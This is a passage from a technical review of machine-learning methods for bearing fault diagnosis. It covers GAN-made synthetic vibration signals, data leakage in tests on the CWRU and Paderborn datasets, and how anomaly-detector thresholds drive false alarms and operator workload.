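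Their probability-regularised GAN, PR-GAN, makes such signals to order. It starts from a real window x and a target probability p*, and the generator adds a correction to the window:

x̂ = x + Δ(x, p*)

A classifier f, which averages the outputs of a varied set of networks, then estimates the fault probability of the result. Its parameters stay fixed while the generator trains on a loss with three parts:

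L_G = −α·E[C(x̂, p*)] + λ₁·E[BCE(p*, f(x̂))] + λ₂·E[‖x̂ − x‖₁]

The critic term rewards realism, and the last term keeps the correction small. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, −p*·log f − (1 − p*)·log(1 − f), which is lowest when the classifier's output f equals the target p*. For a target of 0.5, BCE is 0.69 at an output of 0.5 and 1.20 at an output of 0.9, so training changes the signal to bring the classifier's output closer to 0.5.

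Alavi and colleagues compared PR-GAN with a method that needs no generator. This second method adjusts the readings in one real window in small steps until the classifier's output is within 0.05 of the target, up to a limit of 300 steps. They made 500 signals with each method for each of three targets on two datasets.

| | PR-GAN | Direct adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Signals discarded for missing the target by more than 0.25 | 0 to 77 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
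| Mean error in probability, remaining signals | 0.046–0.059 | 0.005–0.008 |
| Remaining signals within 0.05 of the target | 50–68% | 100% |
| Computing time | 44–84 minutes of training, then a fraction of a second per signal | 9–26 seconds per signal |

The GAN was the less accurate of the two, and its speed helps only when someone needs many signals at the same target. A more basic problem with both methods is that the "fault probability" is a classifier's score, and Alavi and colleagues did not check whether half of the signals with a score of 0.5 are faulty. They caution that such signals may be closer to adversarial perturbations, small changes that confuse a classifier but have no physical meaning, than to signals from a half-worn bearing. On the second dataset, where the classifier was right only 86% of the time, about 24% of real windows scored between 0.3 and 0.7. A middling score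 can therefore reflect a weak classifier as easily as a slightly damaged bearing. They also did not show that the generated signals improve any later task, such as training a better classifier.

### How researchers judge synthetic signals

The simplest check is to compare real and synthetic data by eye. Researchers plot the waveforms side by side or use t-SNE, which places examples on a flat map so that similar ones end up close together. On Ahang and colleagues' map, the synthetic faults lay among the real faults and well apart from the healthy windows. Such a map can reveal that a generator's output is all clustered in one small area, but it distorts larger distances and provides no threshold for acceptable data.

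Distribution distances measure how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. Yang and colleagues list several, including the maximum mean discrepancy, which Li and colleagues used to monitor MAD-GAN's training, and the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. If three real windows have vibration levels of 4, 5 and 6 mm/s and three synthetic ones have 5, 6 and 7 mm/s, the earth mover's distance is 1 mm/s, because the values have to move by an average of 1 mm/s to match.

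A generator that only copied its training windows would have a distance of zero from them, the best possible result, but the copies would be useless as new data. An engineer can check for copying by measuring the distance from each synthetic window to its nearest training window. Gracia Moisés, Del Barrio Farran and colleagues (2026) list this check as future work in *Synthetic Spectrogram Augmentation via Semi-Supervised WGAN-GP for Acoustic Industrial Quality Inspection*, a study of the sounds turbocharger housings make when struck with a hammer. Their generated spectrograms looked plausible but were smoother than the real ones.

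Many groups use a classifier to test how realistic their synthetic data are. Ahang and colleagues trained three classifiers on real CWRU faults, then replaced the real inner-race windows in the test set with synthetic ones. Accuracy stayed above 97% at every speed, which they took as proof that the synthetic data were very similar to real faults.

This test is circular if the classifier and the generator learned from the same few faults. Suppose the only recorded inner-race fault comes from a pump whose casing rings at 3,000 Hz. The classifier may learn that ringing at 3,000 Hz means an inner-race fault, and the generator will learn to reproduce the ringing. The classifier will then recognise nearly every synthetic fault, but it could miss a real one on a pump whose casing rings at 2,000 Hz. A high score shows that the two networks learned the same pattern, which may come from the pump rather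 than the fault.

A better test is to train one classifier with the synthetic data and one without, then test both on real faults. Ahang and colleagues also did this. They trained a classifier on real faults from 1,797 revolutions per minute and synthetic inner-race faults for 1,772, then tested it on real windows at 1,772. Over 20 runs, its performance was close to that of a classifier trained on real inner-race faults from 1,772. This is much stronger evidence than the 97%, although the test windows came from the same rig.

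The strongest test for the pump would use faults from machines whose data trained neither the generator nor the classifier. None of the studies described here did this. Deng and colleagues, for example, tested on the same rigs that had supplied their training data, and the turbocharger housings all came from one production batch.

### GANs compared with simpler methods

An engineer can enlarge a dataset without training a GAN. The simplest way is to duplicate the faulty windows, which adds no variety but makes the classifier's mistakes on them count for more. Another way is to alter real windows by adding noise, reversing them in time or flipping their sign.

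SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new examples by interpolating between similar examples of the same fault. If one worn-bearing window has an average vibration of 0.70 and a temperature of 0.60, and a similar one has 0.80 and 0.70, a synthetic example halfway between them has 0.75 and 0.65. This works well for summary figures but less well for raw waveforms. If the knocks come at different moments in the two windows, the blend has twice as many knocks at half the strength, a pattern neither bearing produced. *A poisson flow-based data augmentation and lightweight diagnosis framework* states that conventional oversampling often adds redundant or noisy examples.

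Three studies compared a GAN with one of these methods. In the table, the column for Jalayer and colleagues gives the share of a fault's samples that a convolutional network found when the fault made up only 0.25% of the data. The other two columns give overall accuracy.

| Added training data | Jalayer and colleagues | Ahang and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73% | 85% |
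| Noise, flips and similar changes | 80–85% | 75% | – |
| SMOTE | – | – | 92.45% |
| Wasserstein GAN without labels | 92% | 79% | – |
| Conditional GAN | – | 82% | 98.75% |

The GANs did better in every case, by about 4 to 12 percentage points. That is a useful gain, but each group was presenting its own GAN and had more reason to tune it than to tune the alternatives. In Deng and colleagues' results, SMOTE slightly outperformed the original TimeGAN, which reached 92%. The advantage came from their modifications, so an engineer who uses an existing GAN unmodified may not see it.

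Jalayer and colleagues also tested a classifier that gives extra weight to rare faults, which has much the same effect as duplicating them. Without synthetic data, it found 80–85% of the rare faults, about as many as the convolutional network trained with noise and flips. The comparison is rough because the two used different input features. The classifier also failed on the rare fault when the signals were very noisy.

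A poor generator may make fault diagnosis less accurate than using no synthetic data at all. Sun, Han and colleagues (2025), in *An Advanced Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis under Limited Data*, trained classifiers on ten CWRU conditions with 20 real examples of each. An ordinary convolutional network with no synthetic data reached 34% accuracy. With synthetic data from a standard convolutional GAN, accuracy was 17%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, which they attribute to mode collapse. Their own conditional GAN raised accuracy to 74% with the same classifier. With 200 real examples per condition, the two GANs gave similar results, at 88% and 90%.

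There is less evidence on diffusion models. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which a diffusion model's output was closer to the real data than a GAN's, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy, but this does not show that a classifier would learn more from the diffusion model's output. They also report that training a diffusion model often takes more than ten hours on commercial graphics processors. Few studies, they add, compare generative models with signal processing and conventional networks on the same task.

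### The information in five damaged bearings

Suppose that the plant has records from five damaged bearings, and that a GAN turns them into 1,000 synthetic windows. Let M stand for how this fault appears across all pumps of the type, X for the five records and S for the synthetic windows. The program makes S from X and random numbers that have nothing to do with bearings. Information theory then gives

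I(M; X, S) = I(M; X)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Once an engineer has the five records, the synthetic windows reveal nothing more about the fault. If a sixth bearing would crack in a different place and knock at a different rate, no amount of sampling from the generator will show it. Nor can the 1,000 windows stand in for any of the 29 independent faults that an engineer would need in order to claim a miss rate below one in ten.

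The equation limits what the data contain, not how well a classifier uses them, so it is compatible with the gains in the table. A large network with ten examples of a fault can memorise them. Extra variations make memorising harder and stop the healthy class from dominating the training. Adding noise or flipping a signal helps for the same reason, and it also adds a little of the engineer's knowledge that these changes do not turn one fault into another. Synthetic data can therefore help a classifier learn more from five bearings, but the benefit should shrink as real examples accumulate, as it did for Sun and colleagues.

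Defenders of synthetic data can reply that the equation holds only if everything in S comes from X. A physical model of a bearing contains information that the five records lack, such as how the spacing of the knocks depends on the bearing's geometry and speed. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) reviews a method that feeds simulated vibration from such a model into a conditional GAN in place of random numbers. The GAN makes the simulation look more like real measurements. A classifier trained on real data and the GAN's output was more accurate and less variable than one trained on real data and the unrefined simulation. In another study in the review, a mixture of simulated and scarce real faults gave better diagnoses than measured, simulated or GAN-generated data alone.

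This reply is sound, but the simulation can add only the information its designers put into it. A model of pits in a raceway, for example, contains no information about a loose bearing housing. Yang and colleagues note that most generative models in this field do not explicitly include physical knowledge, so the reply does not apply to the typical GAN.

Real data from other conditions can supply new information too. N2FGAN uses data from healthy running at the new speed, but it relies on the fault changing the signal there in much the same way as before. Sun and colleagues compared their complete GAN-based method with DDC, an older method that trains on additional real data from other domains. The table gives the accuracy of both methods on CWRU and on the team's own gearbox rig.

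| Real examples per condition | CWRU, GAN | CWRU, extra real data | Gearbox, GAN | Gearbox, extra real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74% | 42% | 63% | 54% |
| 50 | 85% | 51% | 66% | 86% |
| 100 | 88% | 93% | 83% | 93% |
| 200 | 90% | 99.8% | 90% | 96% |

The GAN-based method did better with very few examples, but the extra real data gave better results with 100 or more examples on CWRU and 50 or more on the gearbox. Without the extra data, DDC's accuracy at 200 examples fell to 53% on CWRU and 55% on the gearbox. Sun and colleagues point out that data from other domains are usually unavailable in practice. A company with dozens of similar pumps may be an exception, and would probably gain more from pooling their fault records than from building a better generator for one pump.

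## Data leakage in tests of fault classifiers

In service, a fault classifier has to recognise damage in bearings that were not in its training data. Most published tests are easier because they use the same physical bearings for training and testing. This is a form of data leakage. The training and test data share information that the classifier would not have in service, which inflates its score.

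### The CWRU bearings

The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) dataset, which several of the GAN studies above used, comes from a small test stand. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes a 2-horsepower motor, a torque sensor and a dynamometer that provides the load. The experimenters used sparks to cut a single pit, 0.007 to 0.040 inches (0.18 to 1.0 mm) across, into the inner race, the outer race or a ball of each test bearing. They put the damaged bearing back in the motor and recorded its vibration at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower. Each recording lasts about ten seconds.

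Matania, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance*, count 416 recordings but only 12 distinct faults in the collection. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, use the three smallest pit sizes and count 18 faulty bearings, one for each combination of fault type, pit size and end of the motor. The collection has only one pair of healthy bearings.

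Many papers use even fewer bearings. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) follows what it calls the common protocol, with one healthy class and nine fault classes, all from the drive end of the motor. Each class then comes from a single bearing, so researchers cannot train a classifier on one bearing from a class and test it on another.

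The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) dataset probably became the standard test because it is free, easy to use and well documented. The university's *Bearing Data Center* stresses that the experimenters carefully recorded the motor's condition and the bearing's fault for every experiment. Once hundreds of papers had used the dataset, new methods also had to be tested on it to be comparable with earlier ones. Matania and colleagues say they do not know why it is still so popular despite its known problems.

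### How a random split leaks

*Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, from December 2025, uses a typical procedure. The paper cuts CWRU recordings into windows of 1,024 readings that overlap by half, then sets aside 20% of the windows for testing. For one recording, the steps are:

1. Ten seconds at 12,000 readings per second gives about 120,000 readings from one damaged bearing.
2. The program starts a new window every 512 readings, which makes 233 windows.
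3. It draws a fifth of them for the test set and trains the classifier on the rest.
4. Each test window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. If the draw is random, at least one of these neighbours is in the training set 96% of the time. Both are there 64% of the time, and the classifier has then trained on every reading in the test window.

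Removing the overlap does not solve the problem, because two windows from one recording still share the same bearing, motor assembly and sensor mounting. Matania and colleagues point out that taking a rig apart to change the bearing often alters the rig's vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. If all the outer-race windows come from one assembly, a classifier can learn to recognise that assembly instead of the fault.

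Vieira and colleagues show this with simulated data in which the right answer is known. Their data cover 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features indicate whether a bearing is faulty. Each averages 0 in a healthy bearing and 1.5 in a faulty one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Another 48 features identify the individual bearings and are much stronger, with a value of 8.

The best possible fault detector averages the three fault features and reports a fault when the average is above 0.75. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58, so the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations from the mean of either group, and the detector is right 90.3% of the time. When the test samples came from the same bearings as the training samples, the classifiers exceeded this accuracy, which they could do only by recognising individual bearings.

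Leakage also changed which classifier looked better. Logistic regression, which can use all 51 features at once, beat a small decision tree on the leaked test. On new bearings, the tree did better when there were at least four bearings to train on.

### Why a new load is not a new bearing

Some researchers split the data by load or speed instead, for example by training on recordings at 0, 1 and 2 horsepower and testing at 3. No recording is then in both the training and test sets, but *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) explains that the experimenters used the same faulty bearings at every load. A classifier that has learned to recognise a bearing at 2 horsepower can usually recognise it at 3.

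Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, found that models scored much higher when tested at a new load than on new bearings. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. On CWRU, their best classical and neural models scored 0.99 and 1.00 at a new load. When they trained on the two smaller pit sizes and tested on the third, which came from different bearings, the best scores were 0.40 and 0.51. On data from Paderborn University, the best scores on four held-out bearings were 0.36 and 0.33, compared with about 0.25 for guessing among the four classes.

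Splitting the data by load or speed is still useful because it tests whether a classifier copes with changed operating conditions. This can be hard. On the Paderborn data, the best macro-F1 at a new operating condition was only 0.54, even though the bearings were the same. But a plant replaces a damaged bearing, so the next fault will be in a different one, and this split does not test whether the classifier can recognize faults in new bearings.

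Using the same bearing in training and testing is not always leakage. If a classifier trains on a healthy bearing and is tested on that bearing after it has developed a fault, recognising the bearing would lead the classifier to label it healthy, which is wrong. Vieira and colleagues therefore consider this a harder test. The same applies to an anomaly detector that trains on one pump's healthy data and then monitors that pump.

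### One trained model, several test sets

Researchers have reported large falls in accuracy for several years. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, split CWRU by pit size. Rosa and colleagues give the resulting accuracy as 53%, down from 95% with a split by load. According to Vieira and colleagues, accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60% in four such studies. Matania and colleagues tested two simple classifiers on CWRU and got close to 90% when they split the segments at random. When they separated the faults properly, accuracy was lower than they would have got by always guessing the most common class.

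A weakness of these comparisons is that holding bearings back for testing leaves fewer for training, so accuracy might fall because the training data are less varied. Vieira and colleagues ruled out this explanation by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. Their model was a convolutional network that gives a separate yes-or-no score for each fault type.

They set up the experiment differently for each dataset:

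- On CWRU, the network trained on three recordings, one per fault type, with the same pit size and load. The leak-free test used bearings with other pit sizes.
- On Paderborn, they used 17 bearings that were either healthy or had worn in accelerated life tests. The network trained on three of the four operating conditions and 15 of the 20 repeat recordings at each.
- The University of Ottawa (2023) dataset has 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy, with a developing fault and with a severe one. The network trained without the severe faults, so the researchers could later test it on severe faults in bearings it already knew.

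The table gives the AUC, averaged over fault types, for a network that works on the raw signal. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test data | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Some or all bearings from training, at a new load, condition or severity | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Training bearings, repeat recording at the same condition | – | 0.99 | – |
| Unused end of the training recordings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

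On the Paderborn dataset, the same network looks nearly perfect when tested on a repeat recording but does barely better than guessing on a new bearing. The gap in performance between familiar and new bearings is smallest on the Ottawa dataset, partly because only some of the windows in the test with leakage came from training bearings.

In the CWRU comparison, a new bearing always has a new pit size too, so some of the fall from 1.00 to 0.63 could be due to the size. However, Rosa and colleagues found no apparent link between pit size and their model's scores, and they cite earlier work suggesting that size matters less than how the rig was assembled. Vieira and colleagues also examined the features that most influenced the decisions of one of the CWRU networks. These features had similar values for the same bearing, whatever the load, but were inconsistent across other bearings with the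 same type of fault.

The choice of input also affected the scores. An envelope spectrum shows how often the knocks in a signal repeat, which varies with the damaged part. Using it raised the Paderborn score on new bearings from 0.54 to 0.77, while the score at a new condition barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.88. All the inputs scored 0.99 or more on the leaked repeat recordings, so a researcher relying on that test would have had no reason to choose the envelope spectrum.

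### More windows or more bearings

Vieira and colleagues then tuned several models and tested them on new bearings only, over 100 different splits. They added a fourth dataset, HUST, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology. The table compares the network, using its best input, with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. The forest used features that engineers designed by hand.

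| Dataset | Bearings | Network AUC | Random forest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Paderborn | 17 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| CWRU | 20 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| HUST | 33 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The simpler method scored higher on two of the four. Even the better scores can come with many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of outer-race faults on Paderborn, the network also reported an outer-race fault in 60% of the windows that had none. On Ottawa, the equivalent figure was 8% for outer-race faults but 46% for damage to the cage that holds the balls.

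The next experiment varied the number of training bearings. For the Ottawa dataset, each network trained on one, two, three or four of the five bearings for each fault, and the length of training was adjusted so that every network processed about the same number of samples. Scores rose with the number of bearings, as they did on the other three datasets.

Using CWRU, Rosa and colleagues had already separated the effect of having less training data from the effect of having fewer bearings. Their model's AUC was 0.91 when it trained on two-thirds of the faulty bearings. AUC was 0.90 when they halved the training data by using half of each recording from the same bearings, but fell to 0.80 when they halved it by using half as many bearings.

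### How common leakage is

Vieira and colleagues cite a review of studies published between 2008 and 2020, in which 40 of the 41 that used CWRU had designs open to this bias. They also cite a count by Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 that used Paderborn data. Only six of these had rigorous splits. Another ten were likely to be affected by the bias, but the count does not show that the remaining 39 were wrong.

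Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 themselves, ten drawn at random from suitable papers in one leading journal and eight from elsewhere. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by condition and one did not explain its split. None reported splitting by bearing. All 18 reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%. The sample is small and only partly random, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away.

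Not every high score comes from leakage. A few Paderborn studies apparently used different bearings for training and testing and still reported very high accuracy, including 98.3% in the paper that introduced the dataset. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results and do not explain the difference.

Some newer papers are more careful. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) states that its CWRU tests cover changes in operating conditions but not independent bearings. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) holds out both physical bearings and an operating condition on Paderborn. Its authors took all 15 bearings from a published list so that their results could not influence the choice.

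### Leakage through a generator

A GAN can also leak test information into the training set if it is trained before the data are split. Suppose an engineer trains a GAN on ten windows of an outer-race fault, then moves two of them to the test set. If the generator mostly copies its training windows, about 200 of every 1,000 synthetic windows added to the classifier's training set will be near-copies of the two test windows. Vieira and colleagues warn against any augmentation before the split for this reason, and Knap and colleagues fix the split before cutting the recordings into windows.

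Splitting the data before training the generator does not prevent leakage if the training and test windows come from the same bearing. The generator will still copy that bearing's own vibration, like the ringing pump casing in the earlier example, and the classifier will have 1,000 more examples from which to learn to recognize the bearing. Its test score may well rise as a result, and researchers will attribute the improvement to the synthetic faults.

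This problem affects the gains described in the previous section. Ahang and colleagues generated fault data for 1,772 revolutions per minute and tested on real fault data from that speed, but CWRU used the same faulty bearings at each speed. Sun and colleagues trained on ten CWRU conditions, which under the common protocol means one bearing for each. In Alavi and colleagues' study, the classifier that guides PR-GAN learned to separate healthy CWRU windows from faulty ones, and all the healthy windows come from the same pair of bearings. These studies may show that a GAN helps a classifier recognise a known bearing from fewer windows, but they do not show that it helps with bearings absent from the training data.

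A search of preprints found no GAN study that splits its data by physical bearing, although one may exist in a journal. It is therefore unknown how much synthetic faults would improve a classifier's results on new bearings. The gain could be larger than the published gains, since a classifier with an AUC of 0.63 has more room to improve than one near 1.00. But Rosa and colleagues found that extra windows from the same bearings added little, which suggests that the gain will be small.

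The Ottawa dataset would allow a fair test. For each fault type, an engineer could train both the GAN and the classifier on three bearings and test on the other two, which gives 10,000 possible splits. A classifier trained with the GAN's signals would have to beat both a classifier with no added data and one trained on randomly altered copies of the real signals. When Vieira and colleagues tuned their network on Ottawa, they got the best results by cropping the training signals at random points and randomly changing their strength, which takes only a few lines of code.

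## Thresholds, false alarms and operator workload

Unlike a fault classifier, which gives a diagnosis, an anomaly detector gives only a score. An engineer has to choose the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm, usually without any recorded faults to test it on. The threshold determines how many faults the detector misses and how often it interrupts operators with false alarms.

### Percentiles, standard deviations and tails

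The simplest method is to score a period of normal operation and set the threshold at a fixed percentile, such as the value that 99% of the scores fall below. This works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that healthy data will score the same in future. Scores from the training data are a poor guide, because a model usually reconstructs windows it has trained on better than new ones. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) nevertheless uses the 95th percentile of the training error. Even if new healthy data scored no higher, that threshold would raise 72 false alarms a day for a single healthy pump scored once a minute.

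Setting the threshold on separate data helps but does not guarantee the intended false alarm rate. *Training Strategies for Autoencoder-based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), a study of falsified readings in a power grid, set its threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on validation data. The false alarm rate should have been 1%, but it was 3.01% on the test data. With hourly readings, that is 264 false alarms a year instead of 88.

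A second method sets the threshold at the mean score plus k standard deviations. Its false alarm rate depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. With k = 4, the rule flags about one healthy window in 32,000 if the scores follow a bell curve, but one in 148 if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. For 200 machines scored every minute, those rates produce about 9 and more than 1,900 false alarms a day, respectively.

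Prediction errors often don't follow a bell curve. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, trained networks to predict telemetry from two NASA missions. Every set of smoothed prediction errors failed a statistical test for normality.

Extreme-value fitting models only the highest scores. The engineer picks a high level t and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible family of tail shapes, to the amounts by which scores exceed t. The threshold for a target false alarm rate q is then

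threshold = t + (σ/γ)·[(q·n/N_t)^(−γ) − 1]

where n is the number of healthy scores, N_t is the number above t, σ is the scale of the excesses and γ is the heaviness of the tail. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 healthy windows score above 0.30, σ is 0.04 and the target rate is 0.01%. The threshold is 0.68 if γ is 0.2, but only 0.51 if γ is close to zero. The worn bearing in the earlier example scored 0.55, so it would raise an alarm in the second case and not in the first. If the 200 high scores came from only a few hot afternoons, the engineer could not reliably tell which case applied.

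### Adding up small deviations

A fault that raises every score slightly may never cross a threshold for single windows. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses. Jayakumar and Dey (2026), in *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection*, use the form

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + A_t − ν)

where A_t is the score at time t and ν is an allowance subtracted at every step. The alarm sounds when g exceeds a limit h.

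Suppose the pump's scores average 0.10 when it is healthy and 0.16 when the bearing starts to wear. With ν set halfway between, at 0.13, and h at 3, the sum climbs by about 0.03 a minute once wear starts and raises an alarm after about 100 minutes. On a healthy pump, the sum keeps falling back to zero.

Jayakumar and Dey instead set ν to the average healthy score, which would halve the delay to 50 minutes. But the sum then has no tendency to fall on a healthy pump, so it drifts upwards by chance. If healthy scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, the sum reaches the threshold of h = 3 about every 16 hours and triggers a false alarm. The engineer can raise h to make false alarms rarer, but that lengthens the delay again.

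CUSUM also relies on the healthy average staying constant. If a cold week raised it from 0.10 to 0.14, the sum would climb until it triggered a false alarm, even with the higher allowance.

### TadGAN's moving threshold

TadGAN recalculates its threshold as it moves through the record. Geiger and colleagues use a sliding window a third as long as the record and move it forward by a tenth of the window's length at a time. At each position, the program flags scores more than four standard deviations above the window's mean, then joins neighbouring flagged scores into stretches.

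The threshold adapts to local conditions, but a long anomaly raises the mean and standard deviation used to set it. In any set of numbers, at most one in 17 can lie four standard deviations or more above the mean. For a 30-day record, the sliding window is ten days long, so at most 14 hours of it can score that high. If a worn bearing produced a constant high score for longer than that, the rule would miss it however high the score was, except in windows that included only the first or last few hours. This seriously limits the rule's ability to detect wear that lasts for weeks.

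Next, the program prunes weak detections. It takes the peak score of each flagged stretch, sorts the peaks from highest to lowest and finds the first drop of 10% or less. It then relabels every stretch after that drop as normal. With peaks of 0.90, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.55, the drop from 0.60 to 0.57 is only 5%, so the program keeps the stretches that peak at 0.90 and 0.60 and discards the other two. The rule assumes that real anomalies differ clearly in peak height, while noise produces many peaks of similar height.

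That assumption fails when two faults are equally serious. With peaks of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30, the rule as printed keeps only the first. The original version, by Hundman and colleagues, adds the highest unflagged score to the list and keeps every peak above the last large drop. If the highest unflagged score were 0.28, this version would keep 0.90 and 0.88.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

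Many papers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on labelled test data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), a study of a research reactor, tried thresholds from the 90th to the 99th percentile of the errors on normal data and kept the one with the highest F1. Jayakumar and Dey also report precision, recall and F1 at the threshold that maximises F1.

Setting the threshold on the test data makes a detector look better than it is, because the threshold is fitted to the anomalies in that test. Suppose a test contains five faults and the researcher puts the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. Recall on the test is then 100%. But a sixth fault from the same population is as likely as any of the others to score lowest of the six, so the detector has a one-in-six chance of missing it. The expected recall on new faults is therefore 83%.

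*From Patterns to Threats* (2026) avoids this by choosing the threshold on a separate validation set. This is fair, but it needs labelled anomalies, so a plant without recorded faults would have to use one of the methods above.

### From a rate to a number of alarms

Precision falls further when faults are rarer than in the earlier pump example. If 0.1% of windows are anomalous, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate raises 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones in a million windows, a precision of about 9%. To make half of the flags correct at the same recall, the engineer would have to cut the false alarm rate to just under 0.1%.

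Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces many alarms across a large site. Two hundred machines scored once a minute produce 288,000 windows a day, which means 288 false alarms if all the machines are healthy. Each machine averages fewer than two a day, so a trial on one pump might look like a success.

The number of separate alarms could be lower, because a well-designed system would combine consecutive flags from the same machine into one alarm. If false flags came in runs of five minutes, 288 flags would make about 58 alarms. Alarms could also arrive together, since a hot afternoon might make dozens of machines look unusual at once.

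### How many alarms an operator can handle

Widely used guidance on alarm rates in process plants comes mainly from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the British guide EEMUA 191, whose latest edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The table gives targets for one operator's console, taken from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which drew on the versions of all three documents current at the time.

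| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 10 minutes, stable plant | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

The first target reflects the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the process respond. A flood starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do.

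The fleet's 288 false alarms a day average two every ten minutes. If they all went to one operator, they would put the console in the sub-optimal range even without any real alarms. They would also arrive at 12 an hour, which Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

At most consoles, operators have little capacity for additional alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles in which the median rate in normal operation was already 1.77 alarms per ten minutes. The fleet's false alarms would more than double that rate.

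An engineer might instead allow the monitor a tenth of the target rate, or about 14 false alarms a day. The false alarm rate would then have to be 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent healthy windows with no false alarms. That is six weeks of data from one machine, and more in practice because neighbouring minutes are not independent.

Hundreds of false alarms a day are not useful, even though these limits are only rules of thumb. According to Emerson, the limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The three documents are also not independent evidence. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) describes how the American standard took account of the British guide and the international standard then built on the American one. The IChemE Safety Centre adds that smaller plants and other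 industries may need different limits. Slaugenhaupt argues in ISA's own magazine (*From managing to optimizing alarms*) that effective alarms depend on making the right choices, not on reaching a specific number.

### What people do when there are too many

Operators who receive too many alarms start to dismiss them. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in about ten minutes. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Safety Lore*, this rate led operators to cancel alarms as a nuisance without necessarily recognising what they meant. Many of those alarms had a real cause, so the case shows the effect of overload more than of false alarms.

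Schliemann-Haug cites a study of a routine 40-hour cruise-ship voyage in which 42% of the 370 engine-room alarms needed no action. Alarms averaged only about nine an hour, so a console can meet the guidance on alarm rates and still waste much of its operator's attention.

Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* draws on 40 million events from 11 ships. One cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, but its engineering officers estimated 22, possibly because they had stopped noticing most of them. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* describes crews who silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the alarm circuits, so those circuits could no longer warn of real faults.

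More direct evidence about anomaly detectors comes from NASA, where Hundman and colleagues began piloting their detector in October 2017 on more than 700 channels from one spacecraft. It found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms were a major obstacle to wider use. They report that investigating even a couple of false alarms could discourage engineers from using the detector.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

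An engineer can compare thresholds by putting both kinds of error into one formula:

cost per window = π·(1 − r·a)·M + (1 − π)·f·F

Here π is the prevalence, r is recall, f is the false alarm rate, M is the cost of a missed anomaly, F is the cost of a false alarm, and a is the share of correct flags that people act on in time.

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If catching a worn bearing saves £50,000 and an unnecessary inspection costs £200, inspecting every flag saves money on average whenever more than about 0.4% of flags are correct. The detector with 9% precision is well above that. But this calculation leaves out staffing limits, and 288 one-hour inspections a day would occupy 36 technicians on eight-hour shifts.

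We can use the same formula to test Li and colleagues' defence of MAD-GAN's false alarms on the two water test beds. The share of all readings that a detector flags, shown in the last column below, equals recall × prevalence / precision.

| Test bed and version | Prevalence | Recall | Precision | Readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, best recall | 11.98% | 99.98% | 12.20% | 98% |
| SWaT, best F1 | 11.98% | 63.74% | 98.97% | 8% |
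| WADI, best recall | 5.99% | 99.99% | 6.46% | 93% |
| WADI, best F1 | 5.99% | 33.92% | 41.44% | 5% |

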